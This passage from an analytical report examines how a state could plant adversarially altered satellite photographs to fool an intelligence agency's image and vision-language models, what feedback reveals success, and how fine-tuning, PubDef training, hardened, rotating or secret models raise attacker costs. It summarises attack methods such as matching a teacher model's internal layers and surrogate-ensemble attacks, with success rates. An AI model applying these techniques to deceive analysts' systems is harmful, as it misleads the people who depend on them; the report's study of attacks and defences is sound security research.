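Elovici later helped to develop a partial answer to the problem. Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, use one surrogate to make many altered images and several others to test them. Each image's score is

number of test surrogates fooled / number of test surrogates,

and the attacker uses the image with the highest score. This raised success from about 20%, roughly what random selection achieves, to nearly the level possible if the attacker could have tested every image on the target itself. In some tests it reached 100%.

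The method works best for an attacker with many images to choose from. Levy and colleagues give the example of a criminal who can pick whichever piece of malware is easiest to disguise. The state with the airfield has one site to hide, so it can choose mainly between alterations of similar pictures. In the digit experiment, alterations of the same image had nearly the same chance of transferring, so choosing between them would have helped little. The chances varied more for colour photographs.

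A perfect score can also overstate the chance that a photograph will fool the agency's model. Suppose the state tests the photograph on ten surrogates drawn at random from all the models the agency might plausibly use. A photograph that fools only 74% of the plausible models still has about a 5% chance of fooling all ten surrogates. To rule out success rates below 95% with the same confidence, the state would need the photograph to fool 59 out of 59 surrogates. If the state tries hundreds of alterations and keeps the best, a perfect score by luck becomes much more likely. And if the agency has fine-tuned its model on a private archive, that model may not resemble any model the state can test.

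*How to Choose Your Best Allies for a Transferable Attack?* adds that an attacker who picks a surrogate at random may do far worse than one who can query the target. The state cannot query the agency's model, so it has to look for other feedback.

### Two kinds of feedback

The U.S. Army's *FM 3-13.4* (2019), a manual on military deception, tells planners to arrange for feedback before they begin. They imagine how the enemy would respond to each false impression, work out which of those actions their own side could observe, and ask someone to report on them. They also record what the enemy normally does so that they can recognise a change.

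In the manual, conduit feedback is evidence that the enemy's sensors and staff received the false information and passed it on. Target feedback is evidence that the decision-maker is acting on it or preparing to. For the doctored photograph, conduit feedback would show what the agency's software did with the file, and target feedback would show what officials did after reading the agency's assessment. A foreign state can often see something of what officials do, but it can hardly ever see what the software did.

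### The Allied deceptions of 1944

Before the Normandy landings of June 1944, the Allies had both kinds of feedback. Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom the British code-named GARBO, pretended to run a network of 27 spies in Britain for Germany, all of whom he and his case officer had invented. According to MI5's *Agent GARBO*, he and his German controllers in Madrid exchanged more than 500 radio messages between January 1944 and the landings.

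The British learned from the Germans' replies. In 1942 Pujol sent an accurate report of a convoy bound for North Africa, timed to arrive too late to help, and his German controllers called his reports "magnificent". The praise showed the British that the Germans trusted him. The British also used invented agents to get information from the Germans. One supposedly offered to set up a submarine refuelling base in Venezuela, to find out whether German submarines were refuelling in the Caribbean. A modern informant who handed over a forged memo could learn something similar from an intelligence officer's follow-up questions, but someone who planted a photograph in an archive would get no questions to learn from.

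The British could also read German messages that were not meant for Pujol, because their codebreakers had broken the Enigma cipher. English Heritage's *D-Day’s Bodyguard* explains that the decrypts, known as Ultra, let the Allies check how the Germans had received planted information. The Cipher Brief's *Bodyguard of Lies* notes that the decrypts showed Madrid forwarding many of Pujol's messages to Berlin marked "urgent", which is conduit feedback in the manual's terms.

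On June 9, three days after the landings, Pujol reported that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack would come at the Pas de Calais. Google Arts & Culture describes a decrypted message from after the landings that showed the Allies that the German High Command believed this. Germany kept two armoured and 19 infantry divisions in the area throughout July and August. The position of these troops was target feedback, but it would have been ambiguous on its own because Hitler had expected an attack there anyway. The decrypts gave the Allies a much better reason to think the deception was working.

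HistoryNet says that limits on Ultra and on the double-agent system kept the Allies from using decrypts to evaluate specific reports. They could tell that the Germans believed the overall story, but often not which message had persuaded them. The Allies could trust the decrypts partly because the Germans were convinced that nobody could break Enigma, and so had no reason to fake their own traffic. A modern state that watches another government's public reactions has no similar assurance that they aren't faked.

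### What India learned in 1995

In late 1995, American satellites photographed what looked like preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, in the Indian desert. Burr (2013), introducing declassified documents on the episode, quotes analysts who found the pictures "clear as mud" and puzzled over cables that seemed to change shape. In December the American ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed one photograph to the Indian prime minister's principal secretary and warned against a test.

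Clark (2021), in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test*, says this showed India which signs American analysts looked for. When India prepared again in 1998, crews worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its usual parking places by dawn. They hid shafts under netting, and cables under sand and plants. Visiting scientists wore military fatigues to look like maintenance staff in photographs. India also disguised preparations for a minor missile test at Chandipur, over a thousand miles away, as preparations for a more important one, and American satellites reportedly concentrated on that site. On May 11 India exploded three nuclear devices, to Washington's complete surprise.

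The Americans saw India's first preparations and, in objecting to them, showed India what had given them away. Wisner's photograph was probably not India's only source, since Burr says it also learned from other episodes, but the photograph was far more useful than a bare accusation. Likewise, in the airfield example, if a government confronted the state with a picture of the launchers, the state would learn that its alteration had failed and which parts of the scene to hide next time.

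The Americans' silence in 1998 was much less informative. *India able to evade satellites* (Diamond, 1998) reported that none of the imagery analysts responsible for India was on alert the night the first clear signs appeared, because recent pictures had shown nothing unusual. Burr likewise says that imagery could have given early warning but that nobody analysed it in time. An Indian official who heard nothing from Washington could not have known whether the camouflage had fooled an analyst, the satellites had been pointed at Chandipur, or nobody had yet opened a revealing picture.

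### Missiles spent on wooden launchers

Ukraine got much clearer feedback in 2022, when it deployed wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher. That August, the Washington Post reported that Russian drones had spotted the decoys and sent their positions to ships in the Black Sea. Within a few weeks, the decoys had drawn at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles, according to a senior Ukrainian official, and Ukraine expanded their production. Ukraine had an interest in publicizing this success, but there are few explanations for an expensive missile hitting a wooden launcher in a field other than that the deception worked.

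Russia's announcements were a weaker sign that the decoys had worked. An American diplomat said Russia had claimed to have hit more HIMARS than the United States had sent, and the Pentagon said all 16 it had supplied were accounted for. Some of the claims may have come from strikes on decoys, but Russia had also exaggerated its successes in the past and might have made the same claims anyway.

Even the strikes left it unclear whether a person, a program or both had identified the decoys. The Post's sources described how the decoys looked through a drone's camera but did not address this question. Ukraine did not need the answer to waste Russian missiles, but a state that wanted to improve its rehearsals would, because analysts and software make different mistakes.

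### Scores in returned email

Proofpoint's commercial email filter accidentally let outsiders see how it scored their messages. One part of the software gives each message a numerical score to help identify spam, and the software wrote this score into the message's header, which holds technical details that most people never see. If someone wrote to a nonexistent address at a Proofpoint customer, the customer's mail server could return the message with its header, and the sender could read the score.

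Researchers collected these scores, used them to train a copy of the scoring model, and studied the copy to learn how to write messages that would score better. They presented the work at DerbyCon, a security conference, in 2019, according to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities. Each returned message gave the sender an exact score for a known input, which a missile strike or a diplomatic protest would not, and the sender could try again as soon as the score arrived.

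Proofpoint thought the danger was small. Its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) says that the leaked score was an intermediate figure the product did not use directly to block spam, and that the model played no part in detecting malware. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also used a newer system that adjusted itself for each recipient. Proofpoint had reason to play down a flaw in its own product, but these details would have made a copy of the model less accurate and less useful.

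Customers could fix this easily by rejecting messages to invalid addresses before another server returned them, or by removing the header, which Proofpoint said had no effect on how well the filter worked. An intelligence agency should not be returning scored photographs to anyone, but its software could still give something away automatically. If the software opened a planted web page and loaded a picture from it, for example, the page's owner might see the request. This would be limited conduit feedback, because it would show that something had opened the page but not how a model had interpreted it.

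### Signs a state could watch for

The state with the airfield would have to rely mostly on public events. The table gives rough estimates of how soon each kind of sign might appear and how clearly it would show that an agency had believed planted material.

| Sign | Speed | Clarity | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strike on a decoy | Minutes to days | High | The attacker was aiming at something else nearby |
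| New satellite tasking, meaning fresh orders to photograph a site | Days | Low | Routine coverage, or suspicion about the first picture |
| Removal of the account that posted the material | Hours to months | Low | The platform enforced its own rules |
| A public accusation | Days to months | Medium | A human source or an intercepted message |
| Sanctions | Months to years | Low | Trade disputes or domestic politics |
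| A leak | Days to years | Varies | The leaker was mistaken, or the government planted the story |

New tasking is also hard to observe. An outsider can often predict when a satellite will pass overhead, but not where its camera will point or why. The U.S. Army manual lists increased intelligence collection in one area as a possible sign of what an enemy believes. But an agency might take more pictures of an airfield either because it believed a planted report about it or because it doubted the report.

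A leak could be the most informative sign, since an insider might explain exactly how an agency reached its conclusion, but the state would have to decide whether to believe it. In December 1995 the New York Times reported American suspicions about Pokhran, which the State Department had wanted to keep quiet. Burr says some Indian journalists, politicians and policy experts thought the American government had planted the story, although the reporter had followed a lead from an outside expert.

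These signs are unlikely to show whether software or a person was fooled. If an official accuses a state of building a missile base in an empty field, a model may have labelled the field wrongly and an analyst accepted the label. But the analyst may also have made the mistake alone, or relied on a forged memo and never seen the photograph. When the deception hides something, such as launchers, the attacker may have nothing to observe. The launchers go unreported whether the software filters out the picture, an analyst looks at it and misses them, or the agency never collects it.

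### How much one sign is worth

Suppose the state plants a picture of a false missile base and thinks it equally likely that the agency will believe it or not. If the deception works, the state has a 40% chance of seeing some reaction, such as a public accusation. If it fails, there is still a 10% chance of a similar reaction for unrelated reasons. In 100 such cases, the results would on average be:

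| | Reaction | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception worked | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Deception failed | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The deception worked in 20 of the 25 cases with a reaction, so seeing one raises the state's confidence from 50% to 80%. It worked in 30 of the 75 silent cases, so silence lowers confidence to 40%. Silence is three times as common as a reaction, so the state will usually end up slightly less confident than it began. Katzir and Elovici's traveller would refuse to accept even the 80% confidence that follows a reaction.

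The same calculation works with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. The state multiplies its earlier odds by

chance of the sign if the deception worked / chance of the sign if it failed.

For a reaction this ratio is 0.4 / 0.1, or 4, so even odds become four to one. A second, independent reaction of the same kind would make them sixteen to one, a probability of about 94%. But signs are often connected. If an official makes an accusation and three newspapers repeat it, the state has seen only one independent sign.

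When a state is hiding something, a foreign government's silence is weak evidence that the deception worked. Suppose the government would protest 30% of the time if its intelligence agency noticed the launchers, and 2% of the time if the agency missed them but someone else reported them. If the state again starts from even odds, silence raises its confidence that the agency missed them to only 58%.

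To learn which part of the system failed, the state needs a sign that is more likely under one explanation than another. If accusations are equally common after a model's mistake and after an analyst's, the likelihood ratio is 1, and an accusation is no evidence of which of them made the mistake. The state could become fairly sure that its picture had worked without knowing whether its surrogate model contributed.

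### Hiding and staging reactions

A defender can weaken these inferences by reacting the same way whether or not the deception worked. If the chance of a reaction is 40% in both cases, the ratio is 1, and the state's confidence that the deception worked stays at 50% whatever it sees. If the defender reacts more often to failed deceptions, say 60% of the time compared with 40% for successful ones, a reaction that looks like success should lower the state's confidence to 40%.

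In practice the agency can stage reactions only to the deceptions it detects, because when it believes a false picture, it does not know that it needs to disguise its reaction. Suppose it detects half of the failed deceptions and never collects or notices the rest, which still produce chance reactions 10% of the time. To raise the overall reaction rate for failures to 40%, it would have to stage reactions to 70% of those it detects, since half of 70% plus half of 10% is 40%.

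The U.S. Army manual gives commanders four options after they confirm an enemy deception. They can ignore it, which avoids revealing that they can detect such tricks. They can expose it, which may embarrass the enemy but also tells the enemy that the method failed. They can exploit it by giving the enemy false signs of success until the critical moment, then doing something unexpected. Or they can defeat it by destroying or weakening the enemy's means of deception.

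Staging can harm the side that does it. A convincing strike on a decoy uses up a real missile, which may be what the enemy wants. Sanctions imposed for show would hurt real businesses, and a government that makes an accusation it knows to be false may lose the trust of its allies and its own public. Other agencies might also mistake the performance for a genuine assessment and act on it. False signs of success also encourage the enemy to keep sending planted material, which the agency then has to recognise every time.

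Delaying a reaction is less of a sacrifice for the agency, and it makes the reaction harder to match to its cause. If the state releases one doctored picture a month and the agency always reacts within a week, the state can easily tell which picture caused the reaction. If the agency waits for a random period of up to six months, any of about six pictures could be the cause. But the agency may not be able to wait that long. A warning about launchers at an airfield is of little use after the launch, and a delay in striking a real target gives the target time to move.

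The Americans faced this problem in 1995. Saying nothing about Pokhran would have protected their methods, but they wanted to prevent a test. They also wanted Japan to press India and hoped China would urge restraint on Pakistan, which meant telling more people. Clark says Wisner showed the photograph after the Indians demanded to know why Washington expected a test, though he could have given a warning without it. India did not test that winter. It is unclear how much the warning contributed, since Burr says the prime minister had authorised the preparations but was not going to take the final step.

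## How much custom or secret models raise the attacker's costs

A state can seldom tell from an agency's reactions whether its photograph worked, so it has to rely on how closely its surrogate resembles the agency's model. The table lists four ways the agency can try to make the two less alike, starting with the one that takes the least effort.

| What the agency does | What it needs | What the attacker can still use |
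|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes a public model | Some labelled examples of its own | The public model it started from |
| Trains its model to resist attacks built on public models | Extra computing and a good choice of surrogates to train against | A private surrogate |
| Keeps spare models, or rotates between several | Enough data for several good models | Whatever the models have in common |
| Trains a model from scratch in secret | A very large dataset, chips and specialists | Similar data, or a stolen copy |

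The main experiments on these options altered digital files, so their results apply better to a doctored photograph in an archive than to a painted runway. None tested a model that an agency is known to use.

### Fine-tuning a public model

Researchers often call the public model the teacher and the fine-tuned model the student. The student starts with the teacher's parameters. In an image model, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. The early layers detect edges and textures, which matter in almost any picture, so developers often keep most of the teacher's layers unchanged and train only a new last layer that produces the labels they want.

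Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, showed how to attack a student by studying its teacher. Let T(x) be the numbers that the last unchanged layer produces for a picture x. The attacker picks a target picture t and looks for an altered picture x′ that minimises

the distance between T(x′) and T(t),

while keeping x′ close enough to the original that people will not notice the change. If the match is perfect, every later layer receives the same numbers for x′ as for t. The student must then give both pictures the same label, however much its owner has trained those later layers. The attacker does not need the student's parameters or its training data.

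The researchers tested this on four student models, using 1,000 pairs of pictures for each. They assumed the attacker knew the teacher model and which layers the owner had retrained.

| Student's task | Layers the owner retrained | Gave the chosen label | Gave any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising faces | Last of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Recognising irises | Last of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Recognising traffic signs | Last 6 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.4% |
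| Recognising flowers | All 50 | 1.1% | 37.3% |

Retraining every layer almost stopped the attacker from planting a chosen label, but the attacker could still hide the true label more than a third of the time. The four tests also varied in subject, teacher model and the amount of change allowed, which may explain some of the difference.

The attacker also has to target the right layer of the teacher. Ordinary attacks, which try to make the teacher itself give a wrong label, fooled the students less than 0.3% of the time. In the face test, attacks on any of the last three unchanged layers produced the attacker's chosen label more than 88% of the time, but attacks on the tenth layer or earlier almost never did. An agency therefore gains some protection by hiding how it fine-tuned its model, even if the teacher is easy to guess.

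Retraining more layers can make a model either more or less accurate. On faces, where the teacher model was already trained for a similar task, retraining every layer cut accuracy from 98.6% to 75.9%. On traffic signs, where the teacher was not specialised, accuracy rose from 62.5% with one retrained layer to 96.2% with six. Satellite images look very different from the everyday photographs used to train most public models, so an agency that retrains most of a model might make it both more accurate and harder to attack.

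Retraining more layers takes a lot of labelled data. When Wang, Yao and colleagues cut the number of training pictures from 90 per face to 50, a student model with three retrained layers was right only 19.1% of the time, while one with a single retrained layer was right 97.7% of the time. The NGA plans to spend more than $700 million on labelling images, so it can probably afford to retrain more layers than most model owners can.

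Even a fully retrained student tends to stay close to its teacher, according to the survey *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019). It describes a remedy from Wang, Yao and colleagues, in which the owner trains the student as usual but requires its internal numbers to differ from the teacher's by at least a set amount. The researchers report that this blocked their attacks and hid which teacher the student came from. Standard defences seem less promising. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) finds that they do not work well for models fine-tuned from public encoders, partly because the new task's pictures differ from those originally used to train the encoder.

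An attacker who can query a student may be able to identify its teacher. For each candidate teacher, Wang, Yao and colleagues made an image that brings the output of the last layer the student copied unchanged close to zero. If the student comes from that teacher, its new layer receives almost no signal, and the scores for all labels come out unusually even. This method identified the teachers of all seven students they tested with only the last layer retrained, but it did not work on students with more retrained layers.

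Telling closely related teacher models apart is harder. *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (2021) tried to distinguish a clean teacher from a version of it with a planted weakness. It correctly identified the teacher for 15 of the clean version's 27 students and 19 of the weakened version's 27. The state with the airfield cannot query the agency's model at all, so it would have to attack several likely teachers at once.

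### Satellite models built on everyday photographs

Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing*, tested weaknesses that models for overhead images inherit from public models. They took four public models trained on everyday photographs and retrained the last one to three layers to recognise types of land use, such as airports, harbours and car parks. Their attack used only the public models and 5,000 everyday photographs. They chose 12 of a model's internal numbers that tend to vary together, then searched for a single pattern of small pixel changes that pushed all 12 far above their usual values. An attacker can add this pattern to any picture.

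The fine-tuned models labelled between 87% and 94% of the clean images correctly. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the patterns reduced their accuracy to between 11% and 28% on one collection of images and between 5% and 16% on the other.

The researchers also tested what happens when the attacker guesses the wrong public model. Accuracy then fell by an average of 48 percentage points on the first collection and 60 on the second, compared with about 75 and 80 when the guess was right. Hiding the base model therefore reduced the accuracy loss by roughly 20 to 27 points. This comparison is approximate because the wrong-guess tests included two more model designs. It also covers only light fine-tuning, and any wrong label counted as a successful attack.

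Other studies have found similar weaknesses outside satellite imagery. *Headless Horseman* (2020) cut an image classifier's accuracy by more than 40% using only the layers that come before its labels. In *Pre-Trained Adversarial Perturbations*, Ban and Dong (2022) attacked models fine-tuned for ten different tasks without knowing what the tasks were. Their method increases the activations in the teacher's early layers, which fine-tuning presumably changes least. This disrupts a model effectively but is poorly suited to making it produce a particular wrong answer. When Wang, Yao and colleagues tried to imitate a chosen face in the early layers, they needed to alter the image more than their limit allowed.

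A pattern that works on thousands of pictures saves the attacker effort, but analysts who find it in one photograph of the airfield can check the rest of the agency's archive for it.

### Models that specialise in satellite images

*GeoThreat* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models trained for satellite work resist attacks built on general ones. It targeted two such vision-language models, GeoChat and TeoChat, with an attack built on five public CLIP encoders, without using either target. Like the attacks on GPT, Claude and Gemini, the attack altered one picture until the encoders represented it much like another. It also matched the details that mattered most to the encoders, because a few small objects can determine how a model interprets an overhead scene.

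The researchers used 500 pairs of pictures from two public collections, UCM and SIRI-WHU, and limited the alterations to 16/255. In one test they altered the UCM picture to resemble the SIRI-WHU one, and in the other they did the reverse. An attack succeeded if another language model scored the attacked model's captions for the altered picture and the target picture as similar enough.

| Model | UCM altered to resemble SIRI-WHU | SIRI-WHU altered to resemble UCM |
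|---|---|---|
| GeoChat (satellite) | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| TeoChat (satellite) | 70.8% | 72.6% |
| InstructBLIP (general, open) | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (general, open) | 78.6% | 83.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (general, open) | 73.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5-mini (general, closed) | 50.0% | 70.6% |

The satellite models were slightly harder to fool than the general open ones, but they still gave the false caption nearly three-quarters of the time. Fu and colleagues found the satellite models more vulnerable than the general ones on a separate task, which was to choose a label from a list. Specialising a model evidently does little by itself to protect it from attacks built on general encoders.

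GPT-5-mini did much better than the satellite models in one direction but only two to four points better in the other, a gap that could be due to chance. The reason for its advantage is unknown, partly because Fu and colleagues did not compare models that differed only in age or size. They also do not identify the encoders in GeoChat and TeoChat. If those models contain CLIP encoders, as the surrogates do, that might have made them easier to fool, but it would not explain the whole pattern. Qwen2.5-VL was slightly easier to fool than LLaVA, even though LLaVA contains a CLIP encoder and Qwen2.5-VL contains a different one.

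An older attack method fooled GeoChat between 4% and 21% of the time when it used a single CLIP encoder, depending on the encoder. With all five encoders, it succeeded 30% and 40% of the time in the two directions. The newer method succeeded 72% and 75% of the time. An agency that had tested GeoChat only with the older method would have thought it much safer than it is.

These attacks changed broad descriptions, for example making a model describe a residential area as a car park full of cars. They do not show how often an attacker could make a satellite model name a particular type of launcher. The pictures were also only 224 by 224 pixels, as in the tests on commercial models.

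### Training against the attacker's likely surrogates

An agency can hide its model's parameters and refuse queries from outsiders, but it cannot stop anyone from rehearsing on a public model. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PUBDEF*, designed a defence for this situation. The owner collects public models that an attacker might use as surrogates, prepares attacks on them, and trains the new model to label both the clean and the altered pictures correctly. If x is a clean picture, y its label and x′ a version altered to fool a public surrogate, training minimises

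L(f(x), y) + L(f(x′), y).

Ordinary adversarial training instead uses the x′ that most damages f itself. This prepares the model for an attacker who knows its parameters, but usually makes it much less accurate on clean pictures. PubDef trades protection against such an attacker for better accuracy.

Sitawarin and colleagues tested PubDef on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They paired each of 24 public surrogates with each of 11 attack methods, for a total of 264 attacks, and judged each model by its performance against the most damaging attack.

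| Model | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80.4% | 0% |
| Best ordinary adversarial training | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

The last figure is 62% in the paper's abstract. PubDef lost less than two points of accuracy on clean pictures, while ordinary adversarial training lost 17.

PubDef also worked fairly well against surrogates it had not trained against. The ImageNet model trained on attacks that used only three surrogates and one attack method. It labelled 70.6% of pictures correctly when the attacker used the same combinations of surrogate and method, and 63.0% under the most damaging of the other combinations. Training against all 24 surrogates improved resistance by only about one point and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about one point.

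PubDef did much worse when its training left out a whole kind of surrogate. Sitawarin and colleagues grouped public models by whether they had ordinary training, one of two kinds of adversarial training, or training to cope with blur, noise and other damage. On small pictures, leaving out the surrogates trained to cope with damage lowered accuracy under attack by 31.7 points, and leaving out one kind of adversarially trained surrogate lowered it by 28.5. For an agency using PubDef, covering all the ways an attacker's surrogate might have been trained would therefore matter more than collecting every popular model.

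PubDef is designed for attackers who cannot train or fine-tune a surrogate. That may be true of most criminals, but an intelligence service can do both. Sitawarin and colleagues accept that a well-financed attacker could probably train a private surrogate and might get past PubDef with it, but they did not test this. A private surrogate trained by a familiar method might do little better than the public ones, while one trained by an unusual method could do much more damage.

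PubDef tested attacks built on four surrogates at once, which worked no better than the best attack built on one. But those attacks are several years old, and PubDef's published results do not cover newer methods of combining surrogates. These methods, such as the one in GeoThreat, have improved greatly on attacks of that period.

### Hardened models as surrogates

Ordinary adversarial training can also backfire. *Defense That Attacks* compared models trained with and without it. The researchers built attacks on eight small models and tested them on 16 larger ones, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The table shows the target models' average accuracy under attack.

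| Surrogate | Ordinary target | Hardened target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Hardened | 26.6% | 13.2% |

An attacker does better rehearsing on a hardened surrogate, whether the agency's model is hardened or ordinary. Against an attacker who uses a hardened surrogate, the agency is better off with an ordinary model, which is correct about twice as often as a hardened one. Hardening helps the agency only if the attacker mistakenly rehearses on an ordinary model.

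The researchers think that hardened models use similar features. When they mapped which parts of an ostrich picture mattered most, they found that a hardened model relied on the bird's head, body and legs, while an ordinary one relied on feather texture and patches of background. Different models may rely on quite different textures, but many need to recognise a head or a leg, so a change that disrupts those features is more likely to fool them.

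This result may overstate the danger to an agency. All the hardened models had the same kind of adversarial training, which would make them more alike than models that different organisations hardened separately. They were also trained to resist changes of only 2/255, an eighth of what the attacks used. They were less accurate to begin with, which accounts for some of their low scores.

PubDef probably avoided the problem because its training included attacks built on hardened surrogates, and half of the 24 surrogates in its tests were trained to be robust. An agency that wants to harden its model should therefore at least test it against attacks built on other hardened models. Testing only against attacks built on ordinary models could make the defence look much better than it is.

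### Spare and rotating models

If an agency has credible evidence that someone has stolen its model, it can switch to a spare, which leaves the thief with all the parameters of a model the agency no longer runs. Zhang and colleagues at RAND tested such spares, which they call "shelved" models.

However, each spare learns from only part of the data. In RAND's small experiment, switching to a spare after a theft would have raised accuracy under attack by only two to four points, while splitting the data lowered accuracy by six to eight points even without a theft. Such small differences are a poor guide to larger models. Zhang and colleagues concluded that spares may be worth having only when theft is very likely.

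An agency that already has a spare model can switch to it quickly. Zhang and colleagues estimate that installing new software takes hours, though retraining the people who use it takes weeks. The time the agency takes to notice an attack matters more, and they say it depends on luck, how often people spot-check results, and statistical alerts. If the agency never discovered a theft, it would keep using the stolen model.

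An agency could rotate its models regularly instead of waiting for a theft. If it picks one of three at random each month, and a state's photograph fools them 60%, 20% and 20% of the time, the state's average chance of success is 33%. Rotation also makes feedback less useful, because a state that succeeds in March learns little about the model running in April. But if all three models come from the same teacher model and the same archive, a photograph that fools one may fool them all.

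PubDef reports a similar comparison on small images. Four models were each trained to resist attacks from a different surrogate. If the owner chose between them at random with the best possible odds, and the attacker also chose well, the expected accuracy was 73.0%. A single model trained against all four surrogates scored between 90.4% and 96.3%. An agency with limited data and computing may therefore do better to train one model against several surrogates than to rotate models that are each trained against one.

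An agency could do both. PubDef's designers estimate that ordinary adversarial training for 50 passes through the data takes 50 units of computing time. PubDef takes as few as 26 units, including 16 to prepare the attacks. The agency could reuse those attacks for every later model, so three PubDef models would take 46 units, compared with 150 for three models trained the ordinary way.

An agency could also run several models at once. Suppose three models each miss a doctored launcher 30% of the time, and the agency alerts an analyst if any of them reports it. If their mistakes were independent, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time. But if each model also gave a false alarm on 2% of empty fields, the combined rate would be almost 6%, and analysts would spend nearly three times as long checking false alarms. Zhang and colleagues recommend a version of this for aerial images, using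 separate models to recognise objects at different scales, because a printed pattern is unlikely to work at every scale.

### Training from scratch in secret

A model trained from scratch has no teacher, so it has no inherited parameters for an attacker to start from. But the agency has to replace everything a teacher would have supplied. In one of Wang, Yao and colleagues' tests, a student built from a public teacher learned to recognise 65 faces from ten pictures of each, with 93.5% accuracy. A model of the same design trained from random parameters did little better than guessing.

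How much data an agency needs depends on the job. Google trained InceptionV3, a widely used public teacher model in 2018, on about 1.28 million labelled images in two weeks with eight graphics processors. A rich agency could easily match that for a program that only finds launchers and aircraft. Matching a current frontier model, which can also compare reports, read documents and explain its answers, would be far harder.

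A model that an agency trains from scratch still resembles other models. RAND's attacker, who had to collect separate data and guess the model's design, still did most of the damage possible with full knowledge. In Bai and colleagues' tests, many attacks also worked when the attacker guessed the wrong design, although the surrogate and the target had been trained on the same collection of everyday photographs. An agency that trains on a private archive from its own satellites might be better protected, but no public experiment has measured by how much.

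Secrecy also makes the model worth stealing. Attackers can download a public model's parameters, but they need a spy, a hacker or a captured machine to get a secret model's. Sitawarin and colleagues warn that attackers can recover the parameters of a model once its owner distributes it to users. A drone that carries its own image model would create this risk if the enemy captured it. With the parameters, an attacker could reduce a PubDef model's accuracy to zero.

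Suppose secrecy lowers the chance that a doctored photograph works from 60% to 30%, but a thief with the parameters succeeds every time. If the chance that someone has stolen the model is q, the attacker's overall chance is

30% + q × 70%.

With a 10% chance of theft, this is 37%, so the agency keeps most of the benefit. The benefit disappears at about 43%. The agency might not know which case it is in, and might trust the model too much because it believes the model is secret.

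### What secrecy costs the attacker

The same figures illustrate how much extra work secrecy creates, though success rates in the published experiments vary too widely to give one typical value. If the state plants several items and their results are independent, its chances are as follows.

| Chance that each item works | At least one of three works | All three work | Items needed for a 94% chance that one works |
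|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 94% | 22% | 3 |
| 30% | 66% | 3% | 8 |

If the state needs only one success, halving each item's chance of success gives little protection. The state can plant eight items instead of three and be about as sure of success as before. A rehearsed photograph costs little to make, so the extra expense may be small.

More items also mean more failures, and each failure may expose the operation. If each failed item has a 10% chance of revealing the deception to the agency, the chance of discovery is about 12% with three items that each work 60% of the time, and about 44% with eight that each work 30% of the time. A state that would lose access to a commercial archive if discovered could be deterred much more by this risk than by the cost of making the pictures.

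Secrecy matters more if the deception needs several items to agree. To convince an agency that an empty field is a missile base, the state might need a photograph, a forged memo and an intercepted message that all pass. Halving each item's chance of passing then cuts the whole deception's chance of success to an eighth, from 22% to under 3%.

These calculations assume independence, which is unrealistic if the state builds every item on the same surrogate, because each item's success then depends partly on how closely that surrogate resembles the agency's model. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the two models are close. If they are, each photograph works 80% of the time; if not, each works 5% of the time. The average is still 30%, but the results for three photographs change.

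| | Independent | Built on one surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of three works | 66% | 43% |
| At least one of eight works | 94% | 56% |
| All three work | 3% | 17% |

If the surrogate is a bad match, nearly all the photographs built on it will fail, so a state that needs one success gains much less from planting more of them. It would do better to build some on different kinds of surrogate. Sitawarin and colleagues found that attacks changed pixels in more similar directions when their surrogates had the same type of training, so using two different models may add little variety if they were trained in similar ways.

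By contrast, if a state needs all its items to work, relying on one surrogate raises its chance of success from 3% to 17%, because the items tend to succeed together. This applies mainly to items of the same kind, such as several photographs of one site. A photograph and a memo would probably go through different models, and fooling one would be little evidence that the other could be fooled.

### What secrecy costs the agency

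An agency that gives up a better public model for a weaker secret one will make more ordinary mistakes. Suppose it receives 1,000 photographs of real launchers in a year, ten of them doctored, and the public model misses the launcher in 5% of the undoctored photographs (about 50) and 60% of the doctored ones (six). If the secret model misses 10% of the undoctored ones (about 99) and 30% of the doctored ones (three), switching to it would prevent three deceptions but add almost 50 ordinary mistakes. The switch is worthwhile only if missing a doctored launcher does more than 16 times as much harm as missing an undoctored one.

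A smaller loss of accuracy makes the exchange easier to justify. If the secret model misses only 1.8 percentage points more of the ordinary launchers, the same as PubDef's loss of accuracy on ImageNet, the agency makes about 18 extra mistakes. The exchange is then worthwhile if missing a doctored launcher is at least about six times as harmful as missing an ordinary one. If the agency has enough labelled satellite images to retrain most of a public model, it may lose no accuracy. The main burden would then be labelling, computing and testing time.

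In general-purpose work, a secret model may fall further behind commercial models each time they improve. The agency could use a commercial model for most of this work and a custom model as a second check on the few subjects where a deception would do the most harm. This would limit the loss of capability, but analysts would need to investigate when the two models disagree.

The agency can measure one side of this tradeoff by running both models on its own archive and counting the launchers each one misses. The other side is harder to measure because it depends on how many doctored photographs the agency receives, and the agency can count only the ones it has caught.
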